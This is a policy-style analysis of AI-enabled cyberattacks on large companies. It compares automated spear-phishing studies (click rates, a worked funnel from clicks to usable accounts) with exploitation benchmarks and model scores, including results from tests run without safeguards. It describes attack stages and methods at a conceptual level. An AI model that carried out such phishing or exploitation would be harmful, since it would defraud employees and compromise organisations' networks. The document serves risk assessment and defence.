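# Autonomous AI attacks on large corporate networks: how spear-phishing, exploitation and lateral movement differ in risk

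## How an attack on a large corporate network proceeds

An intruder attacking a large company usually gets into one of its systems first, gains the permissions and network routes needed to reach others, and then steals data, halts operations or demands a ransom. Most intruders want money. According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company Verizon compiles from the records of almost a hundred contributors, organised criminals carry out most of the attacks that come from outside the victim's organisation, and groups tied to states appear in close to 15% of breaches.

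Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help with much of this work. A model can draft a deceptive email to a particular employee. A model connected to tools that run commands and return the results becomes an AI agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent can look for flaws in software or operate a machine that an attacker controls. People call all of these uses "AI cyber threats", but they belong to different stages of an attack. Comparing them requires some idea of what an attacker has and still lacks at each stage.

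### From one clerk to the whole company

A hypothetical freight company has 10,000 employees, a laptop for almost every one of them, several hundred servers, a customer database, and a central directory that lists every account and its permissions. An attacker wants to copy the customer database and then encrypt the servers, so that the company has two reasons to pay a ransom. At the start, the attacker has no account and controls no machine on the company's network.

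An attacker can gain initial access to the network in several ways. In spear-phishing, the attacker sends a deceptive message tailored to one person, for example to get a clerk in the accounts department to type her password into a fake login page. In exploitation, the attacker uses a flaw in an internet-facing server and does not need to deceive any staff. Some of these flaws are known vulnerabilities, which are public and usually have a patch that the company has not installed. Others are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. Attackers can also buy passwords that someone else has already stolen.

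The company can interrupt the attack at this stage by filtering mail, patching software and requiring multi-factor authentication, which demands something beyond the password, such as a code from the clerk's phone. These defences don't always work. Organisations in Verizon's data had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists as under active attack, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Attackers can also get around multi-factor authentication by deceiving staff. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes criminals who posed as employees and asked help-desk staff for new passwords and changes to authentication settings.

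If the clerk falls for the message, the attacker gains a foothold, meaning control of one account or machine, and can use her mail, her shared folders and her standing with colleagues. That is enough for some frauds, such as persuading a customer to pay an invoice into the wrong account, but not for reaching the database, which her account has no right to open. The attacker may also lose access when she changes her password. Attackers therefore tend to install some means of returning, which the company's monitoring software may detect. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) advises treating even a routine malware alert as urgent, because stopping an intruder who holds a single system works far better than recovering afterwards.

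One employee's account rarely gives an attacker access to the whole company, because companies design their networks to prevent it. Administrators give each account only the rights its owner's job requires. They divide the network into segments, so that a laptop in the accounts department cannot connect to the database server. Sensitive systems require a second factor even from people already inside the network. Security staff watch for unusual behaviour, such as a clerk's account trying to connect to 400 servers at three in the morning. In practice, companies fall short of this. In one of Verizon's datasets, 37% of organisations had a cloud administrator account with multi-factor authentication switched off. In another, the median organisation had about 4% of its accounts on passwords that had already leaked, which would be 400 people at the freight company.

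To get past these barriers, the attacker needs privilege escalation, meaning more rights than the clerk's account has. Software flaws matter less here than in the initial break-in. Verizon reviewed the catalogued techniques for gaining rights or stealing credentials and found that tighter permissions counter about 65% of them, better configuration 33%, and patches only about 10%. The attacker mostly exploits careless administration, such as an old account with too many rights or a top administrator who logs in to ordinary laptops and leaves credentials behind. Verizon also used maps of permissions inside organisations to estimate an intruder's chances. At 16% of organisations, someone starting with low-level rights had an 80% or better chance of compromising a key administrative account or piece of infrastructure. The estimate is based on permissions, so it presumably leaves out the chance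 that somebody notices the intruder along the way.

Lateral movement, going from one machine or account to others inside the same network, alternates with escalation, because an account with more privileges gives access to another machine, which may hold credentials for an account with still more. By this stage the attacker has broad access and high privileges, and only needs to reach the particular systems worth stealing from or locking. Network segmentation and separate, hardened workstations for administrators hinder the attacker most at this point. Detection is hard because, Mandiant finds, both spies and criminals use the company's own administrative tools, which make their activity look like routine maintenance.

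The attackers then carry out their objective. Mandiant found data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations and ransomware, deployed or attempted, in 13%. Ransomware groups now target backups, the systems that manage identities, and the layer of software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. Control of that layer lets them lock every virtual server on the machine at once, and without backups the company must pay the ransom or rebuild. Its last defence is an offline copy of its data and identity directory that no ordinary administrator account can reach.

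Some attackers skip most of these steps. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant tracks as UNC6040 phoned employees, persuaded them to authorise a doctored version of a legitimate cloud application, and took their companies' data directly from the cloud service. Later that year, criminals used a zero-day in Oracle's business software to break into systems and steal the documents stored on them. Verizon puts the number of victims at more than 100. A persuasive call or a single flaw can do serious harm by itself when it gives the attacker direct access to the data.

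### Two ways of naming the stages

Security staff have two common vocabularies for the stages of an attack, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) builds on both. The older, the defence company Lockheed Martin's kill chain, has seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the malicious file or code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a channel for sending orders to the compromised machine), and actions on objectives. "Exploitation" is broader in the kill chain than elsewhere in this field, since it includes tricking a user into running a file.

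In the freight company attack, six of the kill chain's seven stages are over once the attacker has a dependable foothold on the clerk's laptop. Privilege escalation, lateral movement and the theft itself all fall into the seventh. A claim that an AI system can complete "most of the kill chain" may therefore describe a system that has compromised only one laptop.

ATT&CK, a knowledge base that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from observed attacks, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as initial access, privilege escalation or lateral movement. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the specific methods for reaching that goal. Verizon counts more than 691 techniques in version 18, of which 176 serve to escalate privileges or obtain credentials. ATT&CK imposes no fixed order, which suits the way attackers move back and forth between steps inside a network. But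 the number of techniques is a poor guide to whether a human or a machine can combine them in an attack.

### How real intrusions begin, and how fast they move

Exploited flaws are the most common way in, according to the 2026 editions of the two best-known yearly reviews, M-Trends and Verizon's DBIR. This is the first time in the Verizon review's 19 years that stolen credentials have not held the top place, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The figures below come from M-Trends and from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

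| Way in | Mandiant, calendar year 2025 | Verizon, November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Phishing | 6% (email only) | 16% (email or text message) |
| Live deception | 11% (voice phishing) | 6% (pretexting) |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 13% |

Pretexting is deception through a made-up story in a live exchange, often by telephone, where the attacker can answer the victim's doubts. The gap between 6% and 16% for phishing is partly due to differences in labelling. Combining phishing and pretexting gives much closer figures of 17% for Mandiant and 22% for Verizon.

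Part of the remaining gap comes from what each firm counts as the start of an attack. Mandiant has a category called prior compromise (10%) for cases in which one group takes over a foothold that another established. Some of those footholds probably began with a phishing email, but Mandiant does not count them as phishing. Mandiant also includes malicious insiders (6%), whom Verizon leaves out of its entry figures. A change in categories also affected Verizon's credential figure, which would have been 16% if Verizon had not started counting pretexting separately this year. Credential abuse at any point in the attack, not just the first step, appears in 39% of breaches.

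Mandiant and Verizon also cover different victims. Mandiant uses its own investigations, and only those in which it could identify the way in. Verizon pools cases from forensic firms, police forces and insurers, counts only confirmed disclosures of data as breaches, and this year gathered bulk data on large extortion campaigns. One flaw in widely used software can produce a hundred victims in such a campaign, which may raise the share of breaches attributed to exploitation. Few of Verizon's victims are known to resemble the freight company in size. Of its 22,625 breaches, 7,153 hit organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 466 hit larger ones, while the size is unknown for the other 15,006. Mandiant's clients are probably a better match for a company of 10,000, though Mandiant doesn't break down its shares by size either. It seems safe to say that flaws open about a third of intrusions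 and deception about a fifth, but more exact figures seem unreliable.

Mandiant reports that the median time between one group's initial access and a second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs the second group's tools during the original infection, instead of selling the access later on an underground market. Defenders can therefore no longer count on a quiet interval after a minor infection. The widely quoted 22-second figure measures only the handoff between groups, so we can infer little from it about how quickly an attacker gets from the clerk's laptop to the database.

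Dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before detection, roughly indicates how long the intruder has for the later stages. The median in Mandiant's data was 14 days in 2025, up from 11. It was 9 days when victims detected the intrusion themselves, and 122 days in espionage cases, where the intruder aims to stay. An ordinary intruder therefore has a week or two to escalate privileges, move through the network and steal data, and much of the defence aims to detect the intruder before it can finish.

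### What makes an attack autonomous

Attacks that run without a human operator are older than language models. The WannaCry worm spread itself between machines worldwide in 2017, but it followed fixed rules and could do nothing where they did not apply. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace autonomous discovery and exploitation of flaws back to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the American military research agency DARPA. Language-model agents differ in that they can pursue a goal over many steps in an environment nobody described to them beforehand. Here, an attack is autonomous to the extent that software, rather than a person, decides what to do next based on what it has just found.

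Attacks differ in how much of the work AI does. At the lowest level, AI only advises. A criminal asks how a certain server works, or has a model polish an email, and does everything else by hand. Most of the uses that Rodriguez and colleagues list from Google's records of attempted misuse, such as research on published flaws and help with scripts, are at this level. At the next level, AI performs a single stage. A person gives an agent the names of fifty employees, and it writes, sends and follows up the messages; or the person gives it a foothold in the network, and it looks for an administrator's account. A person still has to judge the result and use it in the next stage. At the highest level, AI runs an end-to-end attack, in which a person names the target and the aim and the system does the rest.

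Records of misuse do not always distinguish between these degrees of AI involvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 malicious actors it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. The data include both actors who had the model write code for a technique and actors who had it carry out the technique. Of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% exploitation. However, phishing's share of actual breaches had barely changed in years, and Verizon suggests that AI help may not be raising the success rate against organisations. This is a loose inference, because if total breaches are growing, a steady share means that more phishing attacks are succeeding. Mandiant also does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Both judgements are based on breaches from before 2026, and Verizon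 notes early signs that AI's role in finding and weaponising flaws has grown since then.

Still, Verizon's suggestion fits the story of the clerk. A system that writes flawless phishing messages to all 10,000 employees may give the attacker fifty footholds instead of one, but each lacks the same rights and is shut out of the same network segments. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it significantly hinders the attacker, and they argue that AI is dangerous mainly because it lets attackers get through such stages with few resources. Which of these stages does an AI system have to master before the danger changes in kind?

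## What automated spear-phishing can and cannot do

Spear-phishing differs from bulk phishing in how much the sender knows about the recipient. A bulk message, such as a fake parcel notice, goes unchanged to thousands of people, and the sender relies on a few of them expecting a parcel. A spear-phishing message to the freight company's clerk greets her by name, mentions a haulier whose invoices she handles, and asks her to do something she does every week. Romance and investment scams also target individuals, but the criminal spends weeks or months building trust before asking for money. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists these scams among the frauds for which criminals now automate messages in several languages. Most victims are private individuals, so these scams have little bearing on company networks.

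### Which parts of the work AI makes cheaper

A spear-phisher has to research the target, write the message, get it delivered, keep up the conversation if the target replies, and capture something useful, usually a password or a payment. The savings from AI are best documented for research and writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for four targets handled manually, research took about 23 minutes each and writing about 10. The researchers' automated tool, which searched the web, compiled a profile and wrote an email from it, cost about four cents per target. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people in the experiment and described the wrong person for 4%.

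Cheap research makes more people worth attacking. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) points out that an attacker who spends half an hour on each message has to choose the most valuable targets. When a tailored message costs a few cents, every clerk in the company is worth targeting.

AI helps less with delivering phishing messages. Attackers need internet domains to send from, and mail filters start to block domains that are overused. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that writing is probably not the bottleneck in phishing. The FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Attacks counted by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, fell suddenly when a provider of free domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption by criminals could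 also explain these figures. The working group has since counted just over a million attacks in the first quarter of 2025, a historically high number. But all these figures cover every kind of phishing and don't identify who or what wrote the messages, so we can't use them to determine whether AI has made targeted attacks more common.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. This tactic makes sense when each reply takes the scammer hours of conversation. The argument applies much less when the attacker only wants a password, and it would apply even less if an AI system could handle the conversation.

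There is little evidence on how well automated spear-phishing can carry on a conversation with a target or capture their information. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that much of the earlier research covers only the messages, not the fake websites they link to. The main experiments on people use a single email and end when the recipient clicks.

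### The early experiments

Hazell collected the Wikipedia pages of British Members of Parliament and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual messages to more than 600 of them. Each message cost a fraction of a cent. He estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 such emails in under two hours for $10. The experiment showed that personalised messages had become cheap to write, but he never sent them, so it did not test whether anyone would fall for them.

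Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people, whom they had recruited mostly through university mailing lists and flyers and told to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email: an ordinary phishing email, one written by human experts, one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an automatically compiled profile, or a similar AI-written email that a person had checked and sometimes edited. Of those who got the fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for the human experts' email. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, GPT-4's emails had a click rate of at most 44%, compared with 79% for the best human-written ones.

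The match with human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research jobs and sent it to their whole group, whereas the AI tool tailored every message. Each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click moved the result by about four percentage points. The participants had also signed up to receive emails related to their field, which probably made them readier to click than an employee with a full inbox. On the other hand, 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, and some may never have seen the message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, gives the same click rates, so its 2026 date doesn't mean that newer models were tested.

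Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests for language models, takes a different approach by simulating the victim. One model generates a profile of a victim, with an occupation, interests and a cultural background. A model then plays that victim while the model under test tries to persuade the victim to compromise their own security. Human reviewers and an automated grader judge the result. This test does cover conversation, is fast and harms nobody.

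Its results are hard to interpret, though. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, describes a test of the same design. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters succeeded in 24% of attempts, and the version with 405 billion succeeded in 14%. The 70-billion model also simulated the victim and judged the outcome. It may have been better at persuading a copy of itself, or the difference may be noise. Either way, a simulated victim can't consult a colleague or lose a job over a mistake, and the 24% success rate has no clear relation to the 54% of people who clicked in the study by Heiding and colleagues.

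### The 2026 field experiment

The best evidence now comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Starting from email addresses, the researchers could find information online about just over half of the employees. Most of this group received an email that small language models had researched and written without human help. For 100 others in the group, chosen at random, a senior researcher had five minutes to research each person and two to write the email. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by a model.

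| Email | Heiding and colleagues: share who clicked | Czybik and colleagues: share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, human-written | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Targeted, AI-written | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, AI-written with human checks | 56% | not tested |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation multiplied clicks by 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, gives a figure of 2.4. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any, who clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have information online, and roughly 6% of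 them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was somewhat less than double that.

With the same information, the human researcher did more than twice as well as the models, though only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived. Heiding and colleagues found no such gap, perhaps because they used a stronger model or their human experts didn't tailor each email. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and they expect better models to narrow the gap. But the models needed only about 45 seconds and three cents per email, while the researcher needed seven minutes.

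More information about a target did not make the models' emails more effective. Among the third of targets with the longest profiles, only 6.3% clicked, compared with more than 12% in the other two thirds. With a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase and drift from the facts that would have made the message convincing. People with a large public presence may also be warier, but they responded to generic emails only slightly less often than others did.

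In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs, using up to four levels of detail. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each added level. Details that were wrong, or that didn't suit the way the workplace communicates, made people suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI emails based on social media posts as more realistic than real phishing samples (4.17 versus 3.77). Both studies measured opinions, and what people say they would do with an email is a poor guide to what they do at work. The workers in the first study also knew that every email was fake.

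The field experiment has biases in both directions. The university had warned its staff about the exercise and sent them training material a week before the first email, which probably reduced the number of clicks. It had also told its spam filter to let the emails through, though this may have made little difference, since the university's security systems flagged only one of the 3,949 emails exposed to them. For a company like the freight firm, 10% is a more sensible starting point than 54%, but neither figure measures how many accounts the attacker would control.

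### From a click to a usable account

An employee who opens a message has given the attacker almost nothing. Clicking the link brings her to the attacker's website, where she may still become suspicious and leave. If she types in her password, the attacker has captured her credentials, but phishing has produced a foothold only when the attacker can log in despite multi-factor authentication. (A message that gets her to run a malicious file takes a different route, in which the company's monitoring software is the main obstacle.)

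*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) gives rates for the first three outcomes, based on 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020. Recipients opened 35% of the emails for which the system tracked opening, and clicked in 12.5% of all cases. They entered credentials in 3% of the cases where the email led to a login page. If the campaigns with login pages had typical click rates, about 24% of those who clicked also entered credentials.

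No comparable measurement exists for the last step, so the calculation below assumes that multi-factor authentication stops nine out of ten attempts to use a stolen password. In the scenario, an AI system sends a tailored email to each of the freight company's 10,000 employees. The calculation first uses the high click rate found by Heiding and colleagues, then the lower one found by Czybik and colleagues.

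| Outcome | At a 54% click rate | At a 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails delivered | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Opened | at least 5,400 | at least 1,000 |
| Link clicked | 5,400 | 1,000 |
| Credentials captured (24% of clicks) | about 1,300 | 240 |
| Account usable (10% of credentials) | about 130 | 24 |

A click rate of 54% thus becomes a success rate of 1.3%, and 10% becomes 0.24%. When Heiding and colleagues estimated the profits of phishing, they also found no credible figure for how often a click pays off, so they used one from online marketing, where the median share of clicks that end in a sale is 2.35%. The assumption in the table comes to 2.4%, but the agreement is a coincidence and doesn't support either number.

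Even 24 accounts are more than an intruder needs to get started. On the same assumptions, a generic email with a 4% click rate would yield about 10, so personalisation would add about 14, most of them with only a clerk's access rights. Employees reported 5.6% of the simulated emails as suspicious. At that rate, the freight company's security staff would receive about 560 warnings and could block the website and reset passwords.

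Message quality matters more when the attacker sends few emails to stay unnoticed. With 50 emails, the chance of getting at least one usable account is about 5% with a generic message, 11% with the AI-written ones and 25% with the human-written ones. These estimates treat employees as independent, but in practice a company's authentication affects all of them. If it is strong, the attacker will find it hard to get in through any employee, and without it the same 50 emails may compromise several accounts.

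### Fraud that needs no way into the network

Gaining a foothold in the network is a poor measure of a spear-phishing attack's success if the attacker only wants money. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates the mailbox of an executive or supplier and gets the company to send a payment to the wrong account. The freight company's clerk may need only the authority to pay an invoice, not special rights on the network. If the criminal imitates a supplier from outside, they do not need to compromise any account at the company, so multi-factor authentication does not prevent the fraud.

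IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from deceptive email at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. According to CyberScoop, most of the money left by wire transfer, and victims reported just $32.3 million in losses from ransomware. The email losses are more than ninety times as large, but the ransomware total is an underestimate because it depends on what companies choose to report and probably misses much of the cost of halted operations. Still, treating phishing as only the first step of a network intrusion leaves out one of the costliest cybercrimes.

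AI's share of these losses is uncertain. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That is about $40,000 per complaint. The total covers fraud in general, not just against companies. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message, so the true figure could be much higher, although some victims who blamed AI may have been mistaken.

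Payment fraud also lets an attacker recover the cost of automation from far fewer successes. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phish earns $136 and that an AI phishing tool costs about $16,000 to develop. At the median marketing rate, and with the attacker's time valued at Russian wages, the tool pays for itself only after 10,213 targets, slightly more people than the freight company employs. One diverted invoice for $40,000 would cover the development cost more than twice. An attacker who can reach the people who approve payments therefore has good reason to automate, even if nearly all the messages fail.

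### When the target is an administrator

Phishing is more dangerous when the victim is an administrator. If the person who manages the freight company's central directory gives away a usable login, the attacker may be able to open the customer database, create new accounts and switch off protections without first escalating privileges. The attack then requires much less technical skill than usual. Deceiving employees who have direct access to a cloud service, as attackers did by telephone in 2025, has a similar effect.

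Hazell illustrates how costly spear-phishing can be with the 2014 breach of Sony, in which hackers affiliated with the North Korean government reached sensitive data after sending such emails to executives rather than administrators. Estimates of the damage run from $70 million to $100 million, but they cover everything that followed from the intrusion, so they don't isolate the harm that the emails alone made possible.

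AI probably adds least to spear-phishing when the targets are a large company's top administrators. There are few of them, and half an hour of research on each is little work for the access their accounts give. Writing the messages by hand was therefore worthwhile for attackers long before language models existed. Heiding and colleagues make a related exception in their economic analysis, which otherwise favours full automation. They don't expect automation to be the best choice for a single disruptive email to an important person, such as the one that deceived the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

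Here too, the company's defences matter more than whether a person or an AI writes the email. Suppose the freight company has 20 administrators who respond like the university's staff. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, sending human-written emails to all of them has an 11% chance of yielding a usable account, and sending AI-written emails has a 5% chance. Without multi-factor authentication, the chances rise to 70% and 38%. Administrators are presumably warier than other staff, which would lower all four numbers. But some companies leave such accounts without a second factor, and a competent phishing system could gain very broad access at those companies with a single message.

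### How the damage differs from losing the whole network

A payment fraud can cost a company only as much as the deceived employee, and anyone who must countersign, can send. A criminal can repeat the fraud at hundreds of companies and cause enormous total losses, but each company keeps operating. An intruder who controls a company's network can threaten all of its data and servers at once, including the backups it would need to recover.

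Some of the harm from phishing is also easier to undo. Security staff can reset a clerk's password in minutes, and a bank can sometimes stop a transfer if the company notices quickly. Nobody can recall a customer database once a criminal has copied it, even if the criminal needed only one employee's account to reach it. Once an attacker has controlled the directory of accounts, the company can't trust any login until it has rebuilt the system, which may take weeks. Czybik and colleagues therefore put most faith in measures that limit what a stolen account can do, such as network segmentation, minimal rights and multi-factor authentication. They argue that these measures make phishing a manageable incident.

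A system that is good only at phishing also leaves a lot of work to people. In payment fraud, someone has to find a suitable invoice, provide a bank account to receive the money, and move it on before the bank reacts. Heiding and colleagues leave the time it takes to turn a click into revenue out of their profit estimates, and they acknowledge that this makes phishing look more lucrative than it is. In an attack on the network, the remaining work takes more skill. For each of the 24 accounts in the worked example, someone has to log in, find out what the account can reach, and look for a way to gain further rights before the security staff notice. A criminal group with two capable intruders can't pursue many such accounts at once, however many passwords its phishing system collects.

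## What exploitation skill adds

Phishing leaves an attacker with technical work still to do, and exploitation is part of that work. It can also make stolen passwords unnecessary. A vulnerability does no harm until someone exploits it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) defines exploitation as turning a vulnerability into a concrete effect, such as reading a forbidden file or running the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. The more demanding tests of AI systems require them to run their own code, because an attacker who can run code inside a program can use all the rights that program has.

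### Four abilities under one name

The easiest kind of exploitation is running an exploit that somebody else has written. The attacker has to find a company with the vulnerable software and check that the exploit suits the company's version and settings. This still takes some judgement, because many published exploits don't work. Hundreds of useless exploits appeared online after patches came out on 21 October 2026 for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

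Writing an exploit for a known vulnerability is harder. The attacker knows where the flaw is and can see from the patch which lines of code the maker changed, but still has to build the attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes this work as a ladder. The attacker gets the program to run the faulty code, makes it crash, gains control over what it reads and writes in memory, breaks out of the area that confines it, and finally runs code of their own. Modern systems make the upper rungs difficult by placing data at unpredictable addresses and keeping risky programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with few rights. A crash only stops the program, so a model that can crash almost anything may still be unable to break in.

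An attacker looking for a zero-day has no description or patch to work from and doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. Large programs have millions of lines of code, and most of the suspicious ones turn out to be harmless. Sources define "zero-day" slightly differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, counts any flaw that attackers used before a public patch existed, even if the software's maker already knew about it.

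Chaining several flaws against a hardened target is usually the hardest of all. A flaw in a web browser may give the attacker control only inside the browser's sandbox. Leaving the sandbox takes another flaw, and gaining an administrator's rights may take one more. Each step must also leave the system in a state where the next can work. If each step in a three-step chain works 70% of the time, the whole chain works only about a third of the time.

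### How exploitation differs from phishing

An attacker can exploit an internet-facing server without tricking an employee. In the earlier phishing example, about 560 of the freight company's staff would have reported the emails, but they receive nothing to report when an attacker exploits the company's print server. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help either if the flaw lets the attacker bypass the login page. Human error still matters, since programmers create the flaws and administrators postpone the patches. A browser exploit, however, usually works only if someone opens the wrong page or file.

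An exploit can also work against every company that runs the same software. A message about the clerk's haulier is useless at the next firm, so even a cheap phishing system has to start again for each target, but writing an exploit takes about the same work however many companies the attacker uses it on. In August 2026 attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, a widely used print-management product, and hit hundreds of organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. However, Wang and colleagues note that exploits for the kernel, the core of an operating system, often have to suit one particular build. An exploit also stops working wherever administrators install a patch, whereas a good pretext can deceive people for years.

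Finally, attackers use exploits to move inside a network as well as to enter it. An attacker with the clerk's account can use a flaw in her laptop's operating system to gain an administrator's rights, or attack an internal database server that nobody can reach from the internet. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker went from an initial foothold to control of the victim's central directory within minutes. But attackers usually gain further rights through careless administration, so an AI system that can only write exploits would lack much of what an intruder needs.

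### From fifteen flaws to browser engines

In an early measurement, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The models could use a web browser, a command line and a few other tools. Given the public description of each flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of them within five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. The other nine models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%).

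Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, disputed the conclusions, pointing out that the set was small and consisted mostly of common types of web flaw. The criticism is fair, because such flaws seldom require the careful control of memory that makes browsers and operating systems hard to attack. Memorisation is a less convincing objection, since 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended and it exploited nine of those. The descriptions evidently helped GPT-4 write exploits as well as find the flaws. Without them, its success rate fell from 87% to 7%, although it still identified five of the 15 flaws correctly. It exploited only one of those five.

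Later models have overtaken these results. *CVE-Bench* (2025) consists of 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agents of March 2025 exploited at most 13% of them. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and gave the model neither descriptions of the flaws nor the source code. However, OpenAI used the original version of the benchmark, in which auditors had found faults, so the true improvement may be smaller. The flaws were also already public and may have appeared in the model's training data, so withholding their descriptions only imitates a zero-day.

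*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. Given a description of the flaw and the code, the agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best systems of 2025 succeeded about 20% of the time, and the work also turned up 34 zero-days. By June 2026 scores were so high that the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), called the benchmark essentially saturated. Researchers have since built harder successors. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has 920 flaws, and agents must find each flaw, demonstrate it and write the patch. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has 344 bug-hunting tasks in two browser engines and the Linux kernel.

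CyberGym counts a crash as success, while ExploitGym tests the harder step of turning a flaw into unauthorised code execution. Wang and colleagues gave agents 898 flaws, each with an input that already triggered it, and two hours to exploit each one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym but exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws, or less than 2%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, exploited 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. All these tests ran without the developers' usual filters against misuse, so they measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

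The main results also come from programs with their standard defences turned off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with those defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and Opus 4.6's to zero. Old defensive techniques therefore still stop most of these exploits. However, GPT-5.5 ran unauthorised code in 90 further cases by using a different flaw from the one it had been given, often because it had found a more useful one nearby. Some of these may have been known flaws in old versions of the software, but attackers can use known flaws too.

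Lee and Brumley kept all the defences on. They took 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and gave each model the patch and up to 300 turns. Most public models could reach the faulty code and often crash the engine, but GPT-5.5 was the only one to run its own code, and it did so on one flaw. Mythos Preview did so on 18.

### OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

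OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Lee and Brumley's benchmark, ExploitBench, less than four months after they published those results. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, its highest level. The scores below come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran the exploit tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards.

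| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 V8 flaws) | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| OpenAI's newer V8 set (20 flaws) | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | no score given |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro (344 tasks) | 85.4% | 79.1% | no score given |

ExploitBench scores are usually an average of how far up the ladder a model gets, so 78.5% doesn't mean that Sol fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws. A perfect score means the model reached the top every time. But the patches for these 41 flaws had been public for months or years, and a model trained in 2026 may have seen them, perhaps along with working exploits. Because of this problem, called contamination, OpenAI built a new test from 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

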